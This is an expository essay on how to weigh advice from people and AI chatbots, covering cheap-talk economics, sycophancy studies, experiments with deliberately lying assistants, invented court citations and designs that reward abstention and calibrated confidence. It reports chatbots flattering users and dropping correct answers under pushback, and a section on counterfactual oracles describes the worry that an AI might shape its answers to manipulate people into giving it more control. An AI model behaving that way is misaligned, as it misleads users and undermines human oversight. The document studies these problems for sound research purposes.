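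Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They separately gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It missed the rest because at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent.

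## Allowing for what the source wants

Three estate agents may all tell a couple that now is a good time to sell their house. Their agreement is weak evidence, because each earns a commission if the house sells and might have given the same advice in a worse market. Goldman includes a source's interests and biases among the things a novice can consider, but a couple who know about the commission still have to decide how much of the advice to believe.

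### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make and the listener cannot check it. People can still believe such claims when nobody has a reason to lie. Dean's course slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) give the example of villagers who each decide whether to hunt. A hunt succeeds only if everyone joins, and success brings each villager a benefit of 1. The effort costs each villager a different amount, which only that villager knows and which may be slightly more than 1.

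If the villagers cannot talk, nobody hunts. Villagers with costs near 1 stay home because someone else may find the effort too costly. Their absence makes success less likely, which deters villagers with slightly lower costs, and so on. If they all first announce whether they are willing, and hunt only if everyone says yes, the hunt goes ahead whenever it is worthwhile for all of them. A villager with a high cost gains nothing by falsely saying yes.

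An adviser's interests often match the asker's only in part. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an adviser can convey. Suppose a committee asks a surveyor how much to spend on a village hall roof. The right amount is equally likely to be anything up to £100,000, and only the surveyor knows it. The surveyor is a perfectionist who wants the committee to spend £5,000 more than the right amount, a bias of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The committee knows about this bias. For each side, the harm from missing its preferred amount grows with the square of the error.

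The committee can't believe a precise figure from the surveyor. If it took the figure at face value, the surveyor would add £5,000. If it subtracted £5,000, the surveyor would add £10,000, and so on. A fast watch is easier to correct for, because it doesn't get further ahead when its owner starts subtracting ten minutes.

The committee can believe a vaguer reply, if both sides understand it as follows.

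| Reply | Right amount | What the committee spends |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | Up to £13,333 | £6,667 |
| "Medium" | £13,333 to £46,667 | £30,000 |
| "High" | £46,667 to £100,000 | £73,333 |

The committee spends the midpoint of the reported range because that is its best guess of the right amount. If the right amount is £40,000, the surveyor would like the committee to spend £45,000. Saying "medium" leads it to spend £15,000 less than that, but saying "high" would lead it to spend over £28,000 more. The surveyor therefore truthfully says "medium", because the only available exaggeration is too large.

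The boundaries have to fall where the surveyor is indifferent between two replies. When the right amount is £13,333, for example, the surveyor wants £18,333, which is halfway between £6,667 and £30,000. For this to hold at every boundary, each range must be £20,000 wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. A fourth range would not fit, because the extra widths alone would total £120,000.

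The next table shows the best the committee can do with surveyors of different biases.

| Surveyor's bias | Most ranges the committee can believe | Committee's average error |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 7 | £4,700 |
| £5,000 | 3 | £10,300 |
| £10,000 | 2 | £14,500 |
| £25,000 or more | 1 | £25,000 |

With only one range, the surveyor conveys nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved more generally that the asker does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided both sides settle on the most detailed set of ranges available. They may not, since, as Dean points out, the adviser can always talk at random and the asker can ignore it. The choice of words doesn't matter, so the surveyor could use the names of football teams.

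The committee needs to know both the size and the direction of the bias. If the surveyor wanted to spend too little, the narrow range would have to be at the top. If the committee thinks the bias is £5,000 but it is £20,000, the surveyor will never say "low", and will say "high" whenever the right amount is above about £31,700. When the surveyor says "medium", the committee will spend £30,000 on a roof that needs less than £16,000 on average.

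A committee that is sure the bias is only £5,000 could do better still by letting the surveyor set the budget. It would then overspend by £5,000 every time, instead of missing by £10,300 on average.

### Claims that the source can prove

The surveyor would not need vague replies if photographs of the beams could prove the right amount. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with research that the economists Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981 on sources that can withhold information but cannot lie. They argue that an asker should treat silence from such a source as bad news.

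Suppose inspectors give restaurants hygiene scores from 0 to 5, all equally common, and each restaurant can choose whether to display its certificate in the window. If customers assumed that a restaurant with no certificate on display had the average score of 2.5, every restaurant with a 3 or more would display its score. The rest would average 1, so restaurants with a 2 would gain by displaying theirs. That would leave an average of 0.5, so restaurants with a 1 would display theirs too. Only restaurants with a 0 have nothing to gain by displaying their score, so customers can assume that a restaurant with no certificate on display scored 0.

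Askers can learn from an omission in this way only if the source has the proof and they know it does. If inspectors have not yet visited half the restaurants, those that scored 0 or 1 can pass for uninspected ones by leaving their windows empty, and restaurants with empty windows have an average score of 2. Proof must also be cheap, because a restaurant that had to pay for its own inspection might not bother, even if its kitchen was clean.

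The asker also has to know what the source wants them to believe. A homeowner who doesn't mention the state of the roof to a buyer may be hiding bad news, but one who doesn't mention a new kitchen to a tax assessor may be hiding good news. The asker also has to notice when something has been left out, since poor restaurants benefit from customers who never look for a certificate.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and provable claims as two ends of a continuum. Many advisers fall somewhere between, because they could lie but would risk their reputation or licence. An asker can sometimes move a source towards provable claims by asking to see the evidence. A refusal is more informative than silence, because the source can't have overlooked the question.

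### Chatbots that agree too much

A chatbot has no stake in the village hall roof, but its training can bias its replies in much the same way as a stake would. One such bias is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. A chatbot doesn't become more sycophantic when one user learns to discount its agreement, so a user who knows how often it agrees can correct for this, as they could for a watch that runs fast.

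Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot agrees with 95% of users who are right and 76% of users who are wrong. A user who thinks a claim is 50% likely presents it as their own opinion. If the chatbot agrees, the user should multiply the odds by 0.95/0.76, or 1.25, which raises the probability to only 56%. If it disagrees, the user should multiply the odds by 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21, which lowers the probability to 17%. Disagreement is much stronger evidence because the chatbot so rarely disagrees with a user who is right, but this user will hear agreement about 86% of the time.

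The user can learn more by asking in two separate conversations, once as someone who believes the claim and once as someone who doesn't. Most of the time, the chatbot will agree with the user both times, and the user will learn nothing. But if its errors in the two conversations are independent, it will give the same verdict in both about 27% of the time, and when it does, that verdict will be right 86% of the time. A simpler remedy is to ask the question without revealing an opinion.

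Researchers have measured how easily real chatbots abandon correct answers when challenged. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes how the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and invented evidence. Every model abandoned some of its answers, and some even accepted that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

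About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. Together with the fall in accuracy, this suggests that the first objection overturned roughly a quarter of the correct answers.

That is still enough to make "Are you sure?" a poor test. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers in 1,000, and an objection makes it withdraw a quarter of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The figure for wrong answers is a guess, because the published accounts cover only challenges to correct answers. The chatbot will withdraw 225 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so a user who takes a withdrawal to mean the answer was wrong will be misled more than four times in five.

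UNESCO linked the models' behaviour to training that rewards agreement, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment suggesting that training can make sycophancy worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Yazan and colleagues found that a warm manner also makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers.

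### A lean towards yes

Some sources lean towards "yes" even when the user hasn't expressed an opinion. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, tested nine systems on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search engine logs. Three were search engines, three were language models answering without a search, and three were the AI summaries that appear above search results. For the search engines, the researchers simulated a lazy user who accepts the first result that gives a definite answer.

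| Kind of system | Right when the answer is yes | Right when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines (lazy user) | Over 88% | 32% to 45% |
| Language models | Over 77% | Under 65% |
| AI summaries | Over 82% | Under 60% |

These figures leave out replies that gave no definite answer, which were common for some of the models. Qwen-Max gave a definite answer to only 43% of the questions. The reference answers are also imperfect, because a language model worked them out from web pages, though people checked samples of its work.

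A simulated diligent user, who followed the majority of the first three results that gave a definite answer, did slightly better when the correct answer was yes but hardly any better when it was no. Reading more results doesn't help much if most of them lean the same way.

Sycophancy may explain part of the gap for the language models, but it can't explain why the gap is widest for search engines, which only list pages that other people have written. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages may be more likely to support a claim than to contradict it. That seems plausible, since few people write a page explaining that a food does not cause hiccups, but the study did not test it.

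Whatever the cause, an asker should treat a "yes" and a "no" differently. Suppose a search engine is right on 88% of questions whose answer is yes and 40% of those whose answer is no. Starting from even odds, its "yes" raises the probability of yes only to 59%, while its "no" lowers it to 23%. This difference is not visible in the overall scores. All nine systems were right on between 73% and 79% of the questions they answered definitely, but a source that always said "yes" would have done nearly as well, because the true answer was yes for 69% of the whole set. An asker can catch some of these errors by also asking the opposite question, much as Gorbett and colleagues did with pairs of opposite claims.

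### Removing the motive

The surveyor has a reason to exaggerate because the committee will act on the reply. Some AI researchers worry about the same motive in a much more capable source, an AI system that can only answer questions, which they call an *oracle*. They fear that it could still choose its answers to manipulate people, perhaps into giving it more control.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Someone asks it to predict a quantity that will be known later, such as a company's share price in three months. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden permanently, and an automated system waits three months and rewards the oracle according to how close its prediction was.

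If the true price is F and the oracle's answer is A, one suitable score is −(F − A)². On average, the oracle scores best by giving the price it expects there to be if nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by frightening or flattering readers, because it can earn a reward only when there are none. This removes its motive to influence people through the answer, but doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. The scheme also works only if the oracle cares only about its reward and nobody, including the oracle, can tamper with the automated system. It would not work on the surveyor, because the surveyor would still care about the roof after the committee had opened the letter.

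The oracle's answers can be systematically wrong for the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would otherwise have made 6 and the network predicted 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions, but not for published ones. An investor who knew the rule could correct the 6 to 7.8. A network rewarded for accurate published predictions would have learned to predict 10.5, the only figure that would match the company's profit after people read it.

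The oracle can still answer questions whose outcomes the automated system can measure. For example, it can predict whether a medical treatment will work, but only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. People must also not ask a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because the first might foresee this and allow for the effects of the second one's answer. The method doesn't work for questions whose outcomes nobody will ever measure, such as whether someone would have been happier in another city.

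It suits warnings, because people deciding whether to act want to know what will happen if they do nothing. Suppose the oracle predicts that a river will flood a street, and the residents read this and raise the bank in time. The street stays dry, so the prediction was false but useful. The drawback is that the warning occasionally stays hidden, and then the street floods.

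## How well people judge advisers and chatbots

Psychologists have measured how people judge advisers, first with human advisers and more recently with chatbots. Few people calculate odds or keep records when they consult an adviser.

### Advice from other people

In the standard experiment, someone guesses an answer, such as the year delegates signed the United States constitution. They then see an adviser's estimate and can change their guess. Someone who first says 1760, sees 1800 and settles on 1772 has moved 30% of the way to the adviser's estimate, so psychologists say the person gave the advice a weight of 30%.

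Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. People also form a view of an adviser quickly, and a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

Averaging the two estimates is usually the best strategy, according to *Seeking advice*. How much accuracy people lose by giving advice too little weight depends on the adviser. The table compares giving advice a weight of 30% with giving it the best possible weight, assuming that everyone's errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low.

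| Advisers | Cut in typical error with 30% weight | Cut with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| One, as accurate as the asker | 24% | 29% |
| One, with half the asker's typical error | 28% | 55% |
| Eight, each as accurate as the asker | 29% | 67% |

Giving advice too little weight does little harm when there is one equally good adviser. It does more harm when the adviser is an expert. Many experiments supply expert advice, so even equal weight would be too little, according to *Context of advice*. The harm is also large with eight advisers, because people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them (Yaniv, 2012). One explanation for the low weight is that people know the reasons behind their own opinions but not those behind anyone else's.

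Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants could sometimes recognise a poor adviser without learning the right answers. Their advisers gave a best guess and a range, which could contain several clues. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to between 1100 and 2020 is obviously unsure, and one who guesses 1450 clearly knows little American history. A good guess, such as 1778, may help the asker remember the date. A "yes" or "no" provides much less information.

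### Assistants that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments using questions with two possible answers. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe on the pool drops a rock overboard. (It goes down.) The researchers chose hard questions, and the students in the first three experiments got only about half right.

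Each student answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them by text message with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation, and others never did.

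| Fifth question | Feedback? | Switched after the assistant was right 4 times out of 4 | After 2 out of 4 | After 0 out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

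The first two rows come from separate experiments, and the last two come from a third, which assigned feedback at random. With feedback, students relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

In the last two rows the assistant always argued for a false answer, so 67% of the students who had seen it get everything right gave up the true answer after hearing its argument. It was reasonable for them to trust it, because the feedback had shown that it was right on all four earlier questions and that they had been confidently wrong on two of them. Someone who starts out thinking every error rate is equally likely should, after seeing four right answers, put the chance that the fifth is right at 83%.

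The 61% who switched after the assistant gave four wrong answers are harder to defend. By the same reasoning, they should have estimated a 17% chance that the assistant was right, and taken its disagreement as a sign that their own answer was correct.

Jones and colleagues arranged for every student to be right about two of the first four questions and wrong about the other two, and for the assistant to agree with them twice. Students without feedback therefore saw two agreements and two disagreements whether their assistant was perfect or hopeless, and could judge it only by the quality of its arguments.

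The students also could not safely judge the assistant by whether it contradicted what they were sure of. The questions in these experiments were so misleading that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People asking about subjects they know better would probably be better at identifying a bad assistant, even without feedback.

### Whether the truth is more convincing

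The students could have told the assistants apart by their arguments if true answers were much easier to defend. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record could not affect the comparison. The assistant persuaded 81% of the people who had disagreed with it when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

This is a very small difference for an asker to rely on. Suppose an assistant is right half the time when it disagrees with someone. By Bayes' rule, a person it has just persuaded should think there is a 53% chance that it is right, so feeling convinced is very weak evidence.

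True answers had a larger advantage among people who started out confident. The researchers estimated this advantage at about one percentage point for someone 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for someone 90% sure, mainly because people who were confidently right were hard to persuade otherwise. In one version of the third experiment, the assistant sent only a single message naming an answer. True answers then had no advantage, so the students seem to have noticed weaknesses in the arguments and not just in the answers.

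Noticing false answers did not make the students distrust the assistant afterwards. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But in the fifth conversation, the assistant that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right.

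Students often followed their assistant even when they knew it was bad. In the first experiment, students whose assistant had always been wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% of them had just accepted its last answer. The assistant had instructions to mislead them, but they were about as willing to attribute its errors to honest mistakes as to such instructions.

People who enjoy hard thinking were slightly more difficult to persuade. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, although they got more of the original questions right. Assistants that flattered people early in a conversation succeeded more often, but the experiments did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

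### Chatbots compared with strangers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisers in 65%. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, 83% of people switched to GPT-5's answer when it disagreed with them, while 50% switched to a human adviser's.

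People therefore seem to start with high trust in a chatbot, so their trust can fall further than it can rise. By the fifth conversation, 90% of people switched to GPT-5's answer if it had always been right, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were strangers defending answers the researchers had assigned them, so we can't conclude that people prefer a chatbot to a human expert. About half the time, the assigned answer was not the one the adviser had originally chosen. Even when the assigned answer was true, the advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity", which gave the asker a good reason to doubt the adviser regardless of the feedback.

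People also weren't marking the advisers down for being human. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and participants mistook 53% of the human advisers for AI.

The strangers had one advantage for the asker, which was that they lied badly. They persuaded 65% of people who disagreed with them when their answer was true and 33% when it was false, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. If true and false answers are equally common, someone persuaded by a stranger has a 66% chance of having moved to the right answer, and someone persuaded by GPT-5 a 55% chance. (The experiment was too small to establish that the two kinds of adviser really differ in this.)

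### What a chatbot knows and what its users think it knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied models that were explaining their answers, unlike Jones and colleagues' assistants, which were trying to persuade. They gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions and gave a small version of GPT-4o trivia questions. For each answer, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible replies. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not its confidence, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right.

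People overestimated the models' accuracy, and separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence did. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' confidence. Longer explanations were no more accurate but made people more confident, so length, like fluency, is a misleading sign of accuracy.

These models are very old and got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Even a user who knew a model's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. Today's models are right far more often, so high confidence in them is more often justified. But the choice of questions does not explain why people had trouble telling which answers were wrong, or why extra words reassured them.

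### Who checks and who never does

People in the earlier experiments could not look anything up, but Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot, and let them use any website. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot's answer appeared with each question, and the researchers made it wrong on three of the six. For example, it sometimes gave a mosquito as the single man-eating animal that had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from the Champawat district of India.

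Most people either always looked beyond AI tools or never did. Of 199 people, 82 visited other websites on all six questions, 63 on none, and 54 on some. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. One wrote that they "kind of blindly trust" ChatGPT because they used it all day.

Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answer. They visited more websites when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but they judged this poorly, which led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

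Visiting more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate either. This is weaker evidence about the value of checking than it seems, because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. They also had the chatbot give the wrong answer that was most common in search results, so a search was likely to turn up the same mistake. One of the reference answers is also debatable. The researchers give 2009 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, but concede that there is a case for 2000.

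People who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right. But they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so their higher scores may have come from the sort of people they were rather than from the tools.

The participants may also be atypical, because most people who began the survey gave up when they learned they would have to install the extension.

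*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people come to accept a chatbot's errors. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong replies that one should have rejected. The researchers planted false information in a chatbot's replies and recorded every click and keystroke as 77 people answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip.

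People who caught the errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit whatever they pasted. Those who missed them often skipped the reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it. People needed the chatbot's help to finish within the time limits, which must have encouraged copying.

### Planted errors and ordinary ones

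In all the chatbot experiments described here except Steyvers and colleagues', the researchers decided when the chatbot would be wrong. The table of studies in Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, shows that this is common practice. Controlling the errors guarantees that there are enough to study, but it makes the results a poor guide to how much harm people suffer from trusting ordinary chatbots.

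Someone who accepts every reply from a chatbot will be right as often as the chatbot is, whether that is 50% or 95% of the time. At 95%, they might do worse by trusting their own judgment. In one study, most people who switched to GPT-5's answer in their first conversation benefited, because the researchers had given it a true answer to defend about three-quarters of the time.

Rare errors are also harder to learn from. Jones and colleagues' students could see a bad assistant fail four times in a row within half an hour. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who asks it 20 questions has a 36% chance of getting no wrong answers, and would need to recognise any that did occur.

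Assistants with planted errors can also behave unusually. Jones and colleagues told their assistants never to change sides, and the assistants gave in to the person in only 4% of conversations. The chatbots in UNESCO's tests, by contrast, abandoned many correct answers at the first objection. When a person argues with an ordinary chatbot, it may therefore drop its answer more readily than the students' assistants did, whether that answer is false or true.

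Planted errors also don't reveal mistakes that arise in the conversation itself. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used unaltered chatbots to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. They did worse than the same chatbots working alone, and no better than people using their normal sources. Access to a source that can give the right answer evidently doesn't ensure that people reach it.

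Blanchard and colleagues also complain that researchers usually record whether people rely on a wrong reply, but seldom whether they doubted it or tried to check it. People who rely on a wrong reply may still have doubted it, or checked it and missed the error.

### Invented court cases

Court filings contain chatbot errors that nobody planted. Lawyers and people representing themselves have continued to cite cases that chatbots made up, long after a judge fined two lawyers for it in 2023. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged.

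The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 in early May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States (Vaquill, 2026), an increase of about five a day since May. In the United Kingdom, Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

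More people use chatbots to prepare filings than in 2023, and judges and opponents now know to look for invented cases, so these totals do not show that people are becoming more careless. Nobody knows how many filings contained AI research that someone had checked properly, or how many false citations went unnoticed.

The cases show people skipping a check that would have taken little effort. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of those caught were representing themselves. Some may not have known where to look, but the Free Law Project, which published the article, offers free tools for checking citations. Lawyers, who should know where to look, also appear in the database repeatedly.

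People may be tempted to skip checking citations when a chatbot rarely makes mistakes. If a chatbot invents one citation in 100, a filing with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one fake. Looking up all 20 at three minutes each would take an hour. In the spring of 2026, American courts were ordering lawyers to pay from $1,000 to more than $17,000 over fake citations. The courts also struck out their filings and reported some of the lawyers to professional bodies.

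People who pay for a specialist tool still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. Charlotin's database includes filings prepared with such products.

Searching for a case by name also catches only some of the errors. Charlotin distinguishes between invented cases, false quotations, and real cases that do not support the point they are cited for. A search exposes an invented case in a minute or so, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it has been misdescribed.

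People whose job is to catch these errors have made them too. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that did not exist. The following month, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having used AI.

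## Designing systems whose answers are useful but not always right

Lawyers should check that the cases they cite exist, but a chatbot's designer can make them less likely to cite invented ones. The designer could make the chatbot omit uncertain citations, mark them as uncertain, or show the relevant passage of the judgment beside each citation. Each option has drawbacks, and the best one depends on who is asking.

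### Whether to answer at all

The usual tests of language models reward a lucky guess, as most school exams do. OpenAI's researchers found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use scores on these tests to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, which counts only right answers.

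Their remedy is to take off points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer when it is more than t confident and abstain otherwise. The table gives the expected score from answering under four penalties.

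| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Lose 1 (t = 50%) | Lose 3 (t = 75%) | Lose 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, for instance in some Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should include the penalty. Otherwise the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a very cautious model will beat less cautious ones under one penalty but lose to them under another.

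They tested a simple way to make four models more cautious. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Answering once: right | Answering once: wrong | With the consistency check: right | With the consistency check: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
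| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, but it also prevents wrong answers. With it, Gemini 3 Pro gives 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones in every 100, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. The other three models avoid even more wrong answers for each right answer lost.

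The models abstained more when told the penalty, but not enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. These models are about a year old, but the result shows that besides being told the penalty, a model needs to predict well when it is likely to be wrong.

A model that knew more would need to abstain less often, but it would still need to sometimes. Kalai and colleagues prove that for facts that follow no pattern, a model's error rate after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Web searches can fill some of these gaps, but a search may find nothing, and the usual grading then rewards guessing.

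### What caution costs

How many right answers a system withholds by abstaining depends on its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half.

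Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical of the studies they reviewed. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. On 1,000 questions, that is 390 of its 750 right answers, or nearly two for every wrong answer it avoids. With an AUROC of 0.85, it withholds about 28%, or 210. The share withheld falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95, which is higher than any method they found achieves on questions of this kind.

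Such caution makes sense if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. Losing 390 right answers would be unreasonable if people were only settling bets about films.

Newer models do better on tests that penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Net scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above 0. On the version in use in early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

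LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, presumably because it refuses many questions rather than because it knows a lot. A system that refused every question would never hallucinate, so an asker should look at both figures, or at the net score, which combines them.

The net score still uses the same penalty for everybody. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. A designer who builds in a single threshold applies it to every user, even though a mistake would harm some more than others, and users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be.

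### Saying how sure the answer is

A system can avoid choosing one threshold for everyone by giving its answer and stating how uncertain it is. Yona and colleagues want a model's wording to match its own uncertainty. "I'm sure" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" should mean that it might well give a different one.

Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it abstains, its users lose the 60 right answers. If it states all 100 flatly, they get 40 errors that look just like the right answers. If it marks all 100 as doubtful, someone planning a pub quiz can use them as a starting point, and someone measuring out medicine can ignore them.

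A developer can test this kind of honesty without knowing the right answers, by asking each question several times and checking whether the model sounds less certain when its answers vary more. This makes it easier to aim for than never being wrong. A model that hedged everything equally would fail the test and be as little help as a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day.

Yona and colleagues write that expressing uncertainty "dissolves" the trade-off between giving useful answers and avoiding hallucinations. Their claim holds partly because they redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error, so an error with a suitable warning no longer counts as one. Someone who acts on that error will still be wrong. But the warning lets the asker, who knows how much harm a mistake would do, decide whether to rely on the answer.

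Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal also doesn't fix confident errors, which they call "honest mistakes". A model that has learned a false date may give it every time and express high confidence, which accurately reflects the model's state but doesn't help the asker. They think only more knowledge can reduce these errors. A web search might find the right date, but high confidence gives little reason to run one.

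Training a model to hedge well is also difficult. Examples go out of date as the model learns, so an example may train it to say it doesn't know something it now knows. A model might also learn to hedge in response to surface features of a question, such as a rare name, even when it knows the answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have models state a numerical confidence and reward them for accurate numbers as well as right answers. For example, suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and then loses the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. If its answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns 0.4 points on average (0.7 − 0.3). Stating 70% earns 0.49, and any higher or lower figure earns less. An answer with a better chance of being right always has a higher best average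 score, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer just because its confidence is easier to state accurately.

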